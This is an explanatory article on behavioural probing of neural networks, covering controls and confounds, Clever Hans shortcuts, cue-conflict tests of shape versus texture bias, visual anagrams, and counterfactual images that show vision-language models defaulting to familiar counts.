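# Probing trained neural networks with test inputs and generated images

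## Test inputs, responses and what can be read from them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts on examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and a list of its weights tells a human reader very little. Researchers therefore study trained networks much as psychologists study people and animals: they present an input, record what comes out, change the input and record again. An input that a researcher chooses to test one question about a network is a stimulus, and what the researcher records in return is the response. A behavioural probe is any test that draws conclusions from responses to chosen inputs. (A linear probe is a different tool: a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to find out what information they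 carry.)

### A trained network as a function

When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the network is then a mathematical function, *y* = *f*(*x*), with one output for each input. The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for the pixel colours, and text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A neural network computes its output through a long chain of small operations. A unit is one component in that chain, such as a neuron or a channel, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give the example of a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Negative sums are then replaced with zero, so another unit in the same example, whose sum is about −3.02,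 outputs 0. In image networks, a unit is often a filter that slides across the picture and produces a map of numbers. To get a single activation, researchers take the value at one position or average the map.

Unlike a fixed function, a language model can give different answers to the same input, because the software that runs it usually draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Answers can still differ at this setting. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens,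 New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because of rounding. The number of requests that a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the last digits of the sums. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were the same. The effect should matter for a one-word answer only when two answers are almost equally probable, but it is a reason to repeat a test.

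A researcher can record several kinds of response:

- The chosen label, such as "wolf". This is the easiest response to score and holds the least information.
- The probabilities of all the classes. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Google's Inception network labelled a picture of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". The label is wrong, but its probability was only 0.32, with "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21.
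- The probabilities of tokens, for models that output text. A researcher can compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no" instead of waiting for one of them to appear. This takes access that many commercial services do not give: the experiments in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) covered six open models and left out proprietary ones such as GPT-4o for that reason.
- The activation of a unit inside the network.
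- A picture, if the model produces pictures.

Measuring the probabilities a language model assigns to sentences can lead to a different finding from asking the model for a judgement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, cites work by Hu and Frank on fairly small language models. The models assigned probabilities that separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but they did poorly when the researchers asked them to judge grammar.

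### Three kinds of model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. In a convolutional network, a common design for classifiers, the first layers apply small filters across the whole picture, and each later layer combines the outputs of the layer before. According to *Feature Visualization*, by the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems, units in low layers seem tuned to edges, lines and textures, and units in higher layers to shapes and then whole objects. The last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for wolf, dog and fox become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The probabilities must add up to one, so the classifier divides them among wolf, dog and fox even when the photograph shows a teapot. Training adjusts the weights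 until the correct class scores highest on labelled photographs, but it does not specify which features of a photograph should raise the score.

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. Usually, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which a further layer converts into the format of text tokens. A language model then processes the patches and the question as one sequence and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The answer can also reflect patterns in the language model's training text. If the model is asked what colour the banana is and answers "yellow", a researcher cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from the picture or from the many sentences in which bananas are yellow.

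An image generator turns a description into a picture. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the description at every step. Other generators output a picture piece by piece, as a language model outputs words. The starting noise or random sampling differs between runs, so the same description gives a different picture each time, and a conclusion about the model needs many pictures. Unified multimodal models both answer questions about images and produce them. A language model without image output can still draw by writing SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates.

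With a classifier or a vision-language model, researchers usually choose an input and read the response. They can also start with a response and look for an image that goes with it, either by searching a large collection for the photographs that activate a unit most strongly or by computing such an image from scratch, which is called activation maximisation. With a generator, they can request a picture of a wolf and inspect the result. The two approaches are useful for different questions. Snow may appear in every wolf picture a generator produces, which suggests that it learned to associate wolves with snow, but this does not show whether a classifier trained on the same photographs would still recognise a wolf on grass.

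### The parts of a probe

Much of the method comes from the study of brains and animals. Neuroscientists record from single neurons while a person or an animal views a series of pictures. Feucht and Bau discuss a 2005 study in which Quiroga and colleagues found a neuron in the human hippocampus that fired for photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. One of that study's authors has since come to doubt this line of work. The practice of changing one property in known steps over a planned series of trials comes from psychophysics, which measures how sensation depends on the physical stimulus.

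Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, presented him as able to read, count and calculate by tapping a hoof. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, first appeared in German in 1907 and reports his tests of this claim. Pfungst showed the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the number correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered correctly in 6% of 35 trials when the questioner was out of sight, and in 89% of 56 trials when the questioner was in view. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so their discomfort cannot explain the difference. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head when the tapping reached the right number, a movement most questioners made without noticing.

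Those trials had all the parts of a probe. Pfungst had a hypothesis (the horse reads numbers) and a rival explanation (the horse depends on some signal from people). The card was the stimulus, and the count of taps was the scoring rule. The trials in which nobody knew the number were the control, a comparison that keeps everything the same except the one thing under test. In von Osten's demonstrations, the movement of the head had always accompanied the correct number. This made it a confound, something that varies along with the property under test and could explain the result instead.

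Tests of language models are built the same way. *CogBias* (2026) pairs every item that contains a trigger for a biased judgement, such as an irrelevant number, with a matched item that lacks it, and measures the difference between the two responses. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, recommends a control for multiple-choice tests in which the question is removed to check whether the model still prefers the same answer. Her main example is a set of puzzles called the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one of them a trophy does not fit into a suitcase "because it's too small", and the test-taker must say what is too small. By 2020 language models got over 90% right. Elazar and colleagues then cut out the words "trophy" and "suitcase", or the whole first half of the sentence, so that the puzzle could no longer be solved by reasoning. The models still scored above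 chance, which showed that part of their success had come from associations between words.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but free text needs a judge, and many researchers use a second language model. Ivanova warns that this can be circular, because an item that is hard for the model being tested may also be hard for the judge.

A confound is not always visible at the start. Mitchell recounts a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. The infants nearly always reached for the helper. Five years later, a second group pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, infants chose each puppet about equally often. The original group's first author disputed that result in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant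 preference for the helper.

### Why each item gets a fresh context

A flashcard-style test shows one stimulus at a time and records a short answer from a fixed set, such as "yes" or "no". An image classifier processes each picture separately, so their order makes no difference. A chat model's input is its context, which includes everything in the conversation so far. If a researcher shows twenty pictures in one conversation, the input for the last one includes the previous nineteen pictures and answers. A run of "yes" answers or an early mistake may then influence the next answer, so the researcher can no longer attribute it to the picture alone. A fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains only the instructions and one stimulus, avoids this. The software behind *Strong Memory, Weak Control* can put each stimulus in a separate dialogue, and *CogBattery* (2026), a set of cognitive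 tests run on 54 open models, marks the tasks in which earlier material stays in context.

A network starts each fresh context in the same state, which is an advantage over animals and people as subjects. The horse Pfungst tested could get tired and restless, so he alternated trials with and without a questioner who knew the answer to spread these effects over both.

Even in a fresh context, a model may favour whichever option comes first, so *CogBattery* presents the items of one of its tasks in both answer orders. The model may also reproduce an answer from its training data if that data included the test or a close copy of it, a problem called contamination.

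### A worked example: wolves and snow

Suppose a classifier distinguishes wolves from dogs in photographs and is nearly always right. The hypothesis is that its answer depends on the animal. The rival explanation is that its answer depends on snow, because wolf photographs tend to have snow in the background and dog photographs tend to have lawns.

*Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier deliberately built to have this fault. Its 20 training photographs were picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it returned "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned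 snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had led to the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The researcher can expose the fault with four pictures, without looking inside the classifier. To make them, the researcher cuts out one wolf and one dog and pastes each onto the same two backgrounds, a snowy field and a lawn. The scores below, invented for illustration, are the classifier's probabilities for "wolf".

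| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Dog | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The effect of each change is the difference in mean score. Changing the dog to a wolf raises the mean by 0.045, from 0.495 to 0.54, while changing grass to snow raises it by 0.855, from 0.09 to 0.945. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the background. If the classifier labels any image scoring above 0.5 a wolf, it classifies the wolf on snow and the dog on grass correctly and the other two images incorrectly. An ordinary test set would hide this problem. If 95 of every 100 wolves in it stand in snow and 95 of every 100 dogs do not, a classifier that uses only the background is 95% accurate.

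The four pictures do not rule out other explanations. The cue could be brightness rather than snow, which pictures of a wolf and a dog on pale sand would test. The pasted edges might disturb the classifier, but they appear in all four pictures, so they cannot explain the difference between the columns. The one wolf and one dog may be atypical, so a serious test would use dozens of each. It would also be useful to test a snowy field with no animal, the counterpart of Ivanova's test with the question removed. If the empty field also scores 0.9 for "wolf", the animal is hardly needed for that score.

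Snow can be a useful cue. Feucht and Bau describe a scene-recognition network in which one unit responds to snow, and switching that unit off lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. Relying on snow is a fault in the wolf classifier because the label is supposed to depend on the animal. Machine-learning researchers call reliance on an unintended cue "Clever Hans" behaviour, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains how the term was borrowed.

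Classifiers can also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two systems that both did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One, an older type of classifier and not a neural network, recognised horses largely by a line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting the text out sharply lowered the score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the text made almost no difference to the other system, which was a neural network. But that network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the researchers' software added at the borders to make the pictures square.

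## Pictures in which shape and texture disagree

The wolf and dog pictures in the last section separate an animal from its background, which is fairly easy because the two occupy different parts of the picture. Separating two properties of the animal itself is harder. Photographs of cats nearly always show both a cat's outline and its fur, so a classifier that returns "cat" could be using either. A cue is a kind of information that could drive the response, such as shape, texture or colour. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object class with the texture of another, so the two cues point to different answers.

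The best-known experiment with such images, from 2018, led to one of the most influential claims about image classifiers, that they rely mainly on texture whereas people rely on shape. Since 2025, three groups have published tests that cast doubt on the claim or the method of measurement.

### The original experiment

Many researchers took the progression from edges to whole objects in convolutional networks to mean that these networks recognise things by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this the shape hypothesis and tested it against the idea that texture matters more. Earlier work had given them reasons to take texture seriously. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers scrambled the objects' overall shape, and they did badly on sketches. Brendel and Bethge had also built BagNets, which classify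 a picture using small windows and cannot relate distant parts of it to each other. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet included the correct label in its top five for 70% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes.

The group first collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, cat and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, such as a patch of elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then turned the objects into black silhouettes and into line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes and even worse on the line drawings. They had learned from photographs and had never processed a line drawing, so their poor results could be due to the unfamiliar kind of picture rather than a reliance on texture.

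To get round this, Geirhos and colleagues needed pictures that looked more like photographs but in which shape and texture still disagreed. They used style transfer, which computes a new image from two others with the help of a trained network. The software adjusts the new image's pixels until its activations approximately match those for the first picture (a cat) at each position, and the network's channels tend to be active together in approximately the same combinations as for the second picture (elephant skin). The first condition preserves the layout of the cat picture. The second ignores position, so it carries over the surface pattern without the outline of an elephant. In one example, the network ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for the cat picture and "Indian elephant" 81% for the skin. For the combined picture, it gave "Indian elephant" 64%, and no kind of cat was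 among its top three labels.

The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. The group made 1,280, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the two categories were the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. Ten people viewed the pictures. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that there was no right or wrong answer. The group also showed the same pictures to four networks from 2012 to 2015 that were trained on ImageNet.

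The score is the shape bias:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither category. If a network returns the shape category for 200 pictures, the texture category for 600 and something else for 400, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

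To find out where the difference came from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate on images with most kinds of noise and distortion, although its training had included none of them. Since the architecture was the same, they concluded that the preference for texture came from the training photographs rather than the network's design.

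### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to several features of this experiment. Style transfer carries over the second picture's colours and pieces of its contours as well as its texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture gets more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. The participants answered by clicking on icons, which show the outlines of objects and may have steered them towards shape.

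Their other objection concerns what a conflict can measure at all. The cue that wins may be the more conspicuous one in that picture, and this need not be the cue that the network depends on in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore leave the picture free of conflict, weaken one cue and measure how much of the original accuracy remains. They have two transformations for each cue:

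- For shape, patch shuffling cuts the picture into a grid of squares and puts them in random order. A 3 × 3 grid destroys the overall arrangement but leaves large parts intact ("global shape"). A 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too ("local shape"). Patch rotation turns the squares and leaves them in place.
- For texture, a bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths fur but keeps strong edges. Gaussian blur smooths everything.
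- For colour, they convert the picture to greyscale or swap its colour channels.

The main comparison used 50 photographs for each of 16 categories. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any given photograph. This time the buttons were labelled with the category names in alphabetical order, and an extra button was labelled "not clear". The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained in the 2025 experiment.

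| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ordinary ResNet-50, the type of network with a shape bias of 22% in 2018, kept four-fifths of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture, but lost nearly three-quarters when shuffling broke up the local shapes. A network that relied on fine surface patterns should do the reverse, because shuffling leaves the fur inside each square intact. Training also matters a great deal. The same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape, while EfficientNet,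 a newer design, kept only 24%. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people.

The ranking stayed the same when the group changed how it scored answers. It had counted an answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 0.5. When it instead took the most probable category, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 84% without texture and 36% without local shape. The group also tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately, and in 88% of them removing local shape did more damage than removing texture.

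The 80% figure is probably too high, because the photographs were mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Over the 1,000 classes, average retained accuracy was only 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. The filter also removes texture less thoroughly than shuffling removes shape. When Burgert and colleagues checked their transformations on 800 photographs, bilateral filtering left their texture measure at 52% of its original value, while shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid cut their shape measure to 18%. Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the networks may have been trained on similarly damaged pictures, since Cutout, a common training technique, blanks out squares of the picture.

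The cue that matters most also depends on the task. When the group trained ResNet-50 networks on satellite and aerial photographs, removing texture hurt performance much more, perhaps because fields and residential areas resemble textures. Networks for medical images depended more on colour. Results for ImageNet therefore don't generalize to all convolutional networks.

### Can anyone recognise both cues?

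Pictures with conflicting shape and texture can show a preference only if both cues are recognisable. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape category and the texture category of the original pictures. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. One picture reproduced in the paper is of a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, and the keyboard is unrecognisable.

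The group also measured agreement between participants with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This matters particularly for the 2018 human result, because if people often cannot tell that a surface is meant to be a clock texture, their choice of the shape category is little evidence of which cue they would prefer if they recognised both. The sample was small and included acquaintances of earlier participants, but the gap between the two cues is large. Geirhos and colleagues had remarked in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

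The networks also have trouble with these pictures. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 labels, but the usual scoring considers only those that fit the test's categories. Suppose the classifier ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. If rabbits are not among the categories, the scoring counts the answer as "cat". Kim and colleagues scored a range of convolutional networks both ways. When they counted all 1,000 labels instead of the reduced set, average accuracy fell from 20% to 4% for shape and from 30% to 21% for texture. A shape bias calculated from these pictures is therefore based on the minority in which the network recognises either the shape or the texture.

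Shape bias is the number of correct shape answers divided by the total number of correct shape and texture answers, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either one. On 1,000 cue-conflict images, a network that returns the correct shape for 8% and the correct texture for 2% has a shape bias of 80/(80 + 20) = 0.8. A network that returns the correct shape for 80% and the correct texture for 20% also has a shape bias of 800/(800 + 200) = 0.8, although it gives ten times as many correct answers. Shape bias can also rise without any improvement in shape recognition. If a network goes from 20% shape and 60% texture answers to 20% of each, its shape bias doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 only because it has become worse at recognising texture.

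Something like this happens in practice. Adversarial training means training a network on pictures with tiny changes designed to cause errors. On the original pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.22 in the 2026 tests, and a ResNet-50 with one of the strongest forms of adversarial training had 0.74. On the measure that Kim and colleagues propose instead, the adversarially trained network was worse than the ordinary one at recognising both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57).

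That measure belongs to REFINED-BIAS, their replacement for the whole test. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and appear as white contours on black. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. For each picture the software finds the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels and takes one divided by that rank. The average over all shape pictures is the shape sensitivity, and the average over all texture pictures is the texture sensitivity:

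sensitivity = (1/*N*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

where *N* is the number of pictures and each *r* is a rank. If the correct labels of three pictures come first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. The group still calculates a preference, shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, but reads it alongside the separate values, so the 8% network and the 80% network no longer look alike.

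The ordinary ResNet-50 had almost equal sensitivities, 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. This agrees with Burgert and colleagues' view that it does not depend strongly on texture. But two other networks from the 2018 experiment still had higher sensitivities for texture than for shape. VGG-16 had 0.55 for shape and 0.67 for texture, and AlexNet had 0.36 and 0.56. The BagNet with the smallest windows had 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected from its design.

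The results of REFINED-BIAS depend on which classes the researchers picked, because no picture contains two competing cues and the shape classes differ from the texture classes. It compares, for example, how well a network recognises hourglasses from their contours with how well it recognises strawberries from their surface. When Kim and colleagues tried classes with less distinctive cues, they no longer found the expected effects of different training methods. The contours on black are also unfamiliar to the networks, a problem that style transfer was supposed to avoid. The convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes at the first attempt, which is far better than 4% but still less than half.

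The group also criticizes Burgert and colleagues, saying that their method does not fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. The first criticism fits the 52% of texture that remains after filtering. The second seems weaker here, because retained accuracy measures each cue separately against the network's own baseline, so a loss of texture recognition cannot be mistaken for a gain in shape recognition.

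Kim and colleagues also compared the tests on 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. They expected four families of training methods to increase the preference for shape and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result for all five. The suppression test showed no significant change for two of the first four families, but a change for adversarial training. It also pointed towards texture for three networks whose training was meant to teach shape directly. How much these results count against the suppression test depends on whether the expectations are right, and the expectation about training for shape is open to doubt.

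### The same pieces in two arrangements

A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made of the same pieces. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) cut a picture of a wolf into 16 squares that form an elephant when rearranged. Both pictures contain the same patches of surface, so a network that only detects which patches are present cannot tell them apart.

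A diffusion model generates the two pictures together. At every step it estimates the noise in the current image using the description "wolf", and then the noise in the rearranged image using "elephant". The software puts the second estimate back into the original order, adds it to the first and removes some of the combined noise. After many steps the image fits both descriptions, one in each arrangement. The test set has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. A network's Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. Guessing would give 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%.

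Scores on the anagrams varied widely among the 86 networks in the 2025 study. ResNet-50 scored 17%. The highest scores approached the human level and came from transformers trained on pictures paired with text, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, or on pictures without any labels, such as DINOv2. A network's ordinary accuracy does not predict its anagram score. A vision transformer with standard training and a SigLIP network of similar design had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%) but scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams.

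Rearranging the squares changes which ones touch, so a network might recognise the elephant from the new patterns along the seams rather than from its overall shape. The BagNets are a good control for this, since their windows can cover a piece of a seam but never the whole animal. They scored between 1% and 6%. Doshi and colleagues also tested a DINOv2 network that normally scores 61%. When they let each patch of the picture exchange information only with patches at most one or two steps away, the score fell sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers. When they blocked exchange with nearby patches but allowed it with distant ones, the score hardly changed. The network's success therefore seems to depend on relating distant parts of the picture.

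High scores are therefore convincing, but low scores are harder to interpret. The pictures imitate paintings in black paint on a grey background, and a network that learned only from photographs may fail because of the style. The rule that a network must get both pictures right also makes poor results look worse. If its errors on the two pictures were independent, a network that got 17% of pairs right would get about 41% of single pictures right.

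The results for networks trained on restyled photographs matter most for the older test. This training greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score, and the same was true of adversarial training. Doshi and colleagues examined which areas of a picture influenced one of the networks trained on restyled photographs, and found that its decisions still depended on small, detailed patches. On REFINED-BIAS, however, a ResNet-50 trained on both restyled and ordinary photographs had a shape sensitivity of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Both results can be right, because the white contours in REFINED-BIAS include local shapes, such as the curve of an ear, and a network could get better at recognizing those while remaining poor at putting the parts together.

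People kept 97% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues globally shuffled a picture in nine large blocks, presumably because one block with a dog's face is enough to recognise a dog. Shuffling tests whether the arrangement is necessary when the parts are informative, while the anagrams test whether a network can use the arrangement when the parts alone do not identify the object.

### How much of the texture claim survives

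An ordinary ImageNet network does choose the texture category much more often than the shape category on the pictures from 2018. The reduced label set does not explain this. With all 1,000 labels, Kim and colleagues found a texture preference of about 0.8 for ResNet-50, slightly higher than with the reduced set. The three vision transformer designs they tested also chose texture more often on these pictures.

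Defenders of the experiment can also point to its controls. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so a low shape score cannot mean that they failed to recognise the original cat, although it can mean that the transfer made the cat unrecognisable. Geirhos and colleagues also repeated the human test with two more groups of ten people. Those told to go by shape answered almost the same way as people given neutral instructions. Those told to ignore shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. This suggests that people find shape hard to ignore, but both groups used the same icons, and the later finding that people recognise only 42% of the textures offers another explanation.

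In another control, the group filled silhouettes with textures and left the surroundings white, which partly addresses the complaint about backgrounds. People still went by shape, and the networks' preference for texture weakened. Doshi and colleagues later removed the texture from the backgrounds of cue-conflict images. Shape bias rose substantially across their 86 networks, by about as much as it does with training on restyled photographs. The background therefore explains much of the low scores, and the 2018 figures of 22% and 96% should not be treated as a measure of the gap between ResNet-50 and people.

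Burgert and colleagues reject the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. The 2018 paper had already traced the bias to the training photographs and shown that other training could reverse it, so the two groups agree on this point more than their papers' titles suggest.

The two groups also use "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues mean an area with roughly the same statistics throughout, and they count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though it is full of small bottle shapes. Burgert and colleagues mean repeating patterns and fine surface detail, and they would class the outline of a bottle's neck as local shape. Much of the "texture" that networks relied on in the cue-conflict images may therefore have been local shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition, as they suggest.

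All four sets of results fit the claim that ordinary ImageNet networks like ResNet-50 depend heavily on local information, including small shapes as well as surface patterns, and make less use than people do of how the parts fit together. These networks also depend on texture more than people do. Without it, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. The evidence does not show that texture is the main thing such networks use in ordinary photographs. It also does not extend to networks with newer training, several of which come close to people on suppression or on anagrams.

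Shape bias is still a reasonable measure of which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, and neither suppression nor REFINED-BIAS measures this. Researchers who report it should also give the separate percentages for shape and texture, and the share of pictures in which the network recognised neither.

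## Altered pictures of familiar things

If a vision-language model answers "four" when asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has, it may have counted the legs or, as with the yellow banana, given the usual answer from memory.

Researchers distinguish counting from recall with counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one feature changed, such as a dog with five legs. Counting the legs gives five, while recalling how many legs a dog usually has gives four. This resembles the conflict between shape and texture, except that here the picture conflicts with what the model learned during training.

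### How the test works

The researcher generates an ordinary picture of a subject with a well-known number of parts. An image editor then changes only one feature. A person has to check the result because image generators, like the models under test, tend to default to the usual number. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five in its logo.

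The unaltered picture is a control. A model that fails on it too may not know the subject, so its errors on the altered picture would not be evidence of an effect of familiarity. The model can get the unaltered picture right without counting, so success there does not show that it can count.

The question must not suggest an answer. Some earlier tests asked questions such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" about a picture in which the cat was smaller, so the wording of the question could cause a wrong "yes" as easily as the picture could. Vo and colleagues instead asked "How many legs does this animal have?"

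Each answer to an altered picture is correct, familiar (the usual count) or wrong in some other way. The bias rate is the share of all answers that are familiar. If a model's answers to 200 altered pictures include 60 correct, 120 familiar and 20 otherwise wrong, its accuracy is 30% and its bias rate is 60%. Familiar answers make up 120 of its 140 errors, or 86%. A model that was just bad at counting would spread its errors more widely.

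### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo and colleagues built a test called VLMBias with seven tasks. For the animal task, they had o4-mini list 100 well-known species, then generated a side view of each and added a leg. They checked the pictures by hand and kept those of 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. They tested five models from mid-2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The table gives accuracy averaged across the five models.

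| Task | What the researchers changed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added one leg | 2.1 |
| Logos | Changed an element of a car or shoe logo, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1 |
| Flags | Added or removed one star or stripe | 9.3 |
| Chess pieces | Removed or replaced one piece in the starting position | 26.3 |
| Game boards | Added or removed one row or column | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions | Reversed the true answer in half of the figures | 50.9 |
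| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern | 22.4 |

All five models correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got nothing right, and GPT-4.1 did best, with 9.5% correct. Of the wrong answers, 94% were the animal's usual number of legs. When asked the yes/no question "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or its equivalent for the other subjects, the models were right on 100% of the originals and 25% of the altered pictures.

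Vo and colleagues report an average accuracy of 17% on counterfactual images across the seven tasks. That average includes the illusions, half of which were unaltered. The mean of the other six tasks is 11%.

The game boards are weaker evidence than the animals. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and counting 18 or 20 thin lines may be hard for a model whether or not the board is familiar. The perfect score on ordinary boards does not rule this out, because a model can recall the standard number without counting.

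The researchers invented the patterned grids, so there was no well-known fact to recall. In each grid the number of marks per cell rises regularly from the edge to the centre, except that one cell has a mark too few or too many. For that cell, 43% of the answers gave the number that the surrounding cells implied. The rest of the picture, as well as training, can therefore create an expectation strong enough to cause a wrong count.

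### Newer models

The VLMBias scores are now more than a year old. Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4 later in 2025. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) followed with *CounterCount*, a larger test of 2026 models. They made 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, including a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels and a giraffe with five heads. They kept most counts small so that general difficulty with counting would matter less.

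The main test was multiple choice. For a parrot with four legs, the options were two, three, four and five in random order. The group ran 16 models with reasoning switched off, so that each answered without first writing out intermediate steps. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The usual count made up 77% of the errors, compared with the third expected if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options.

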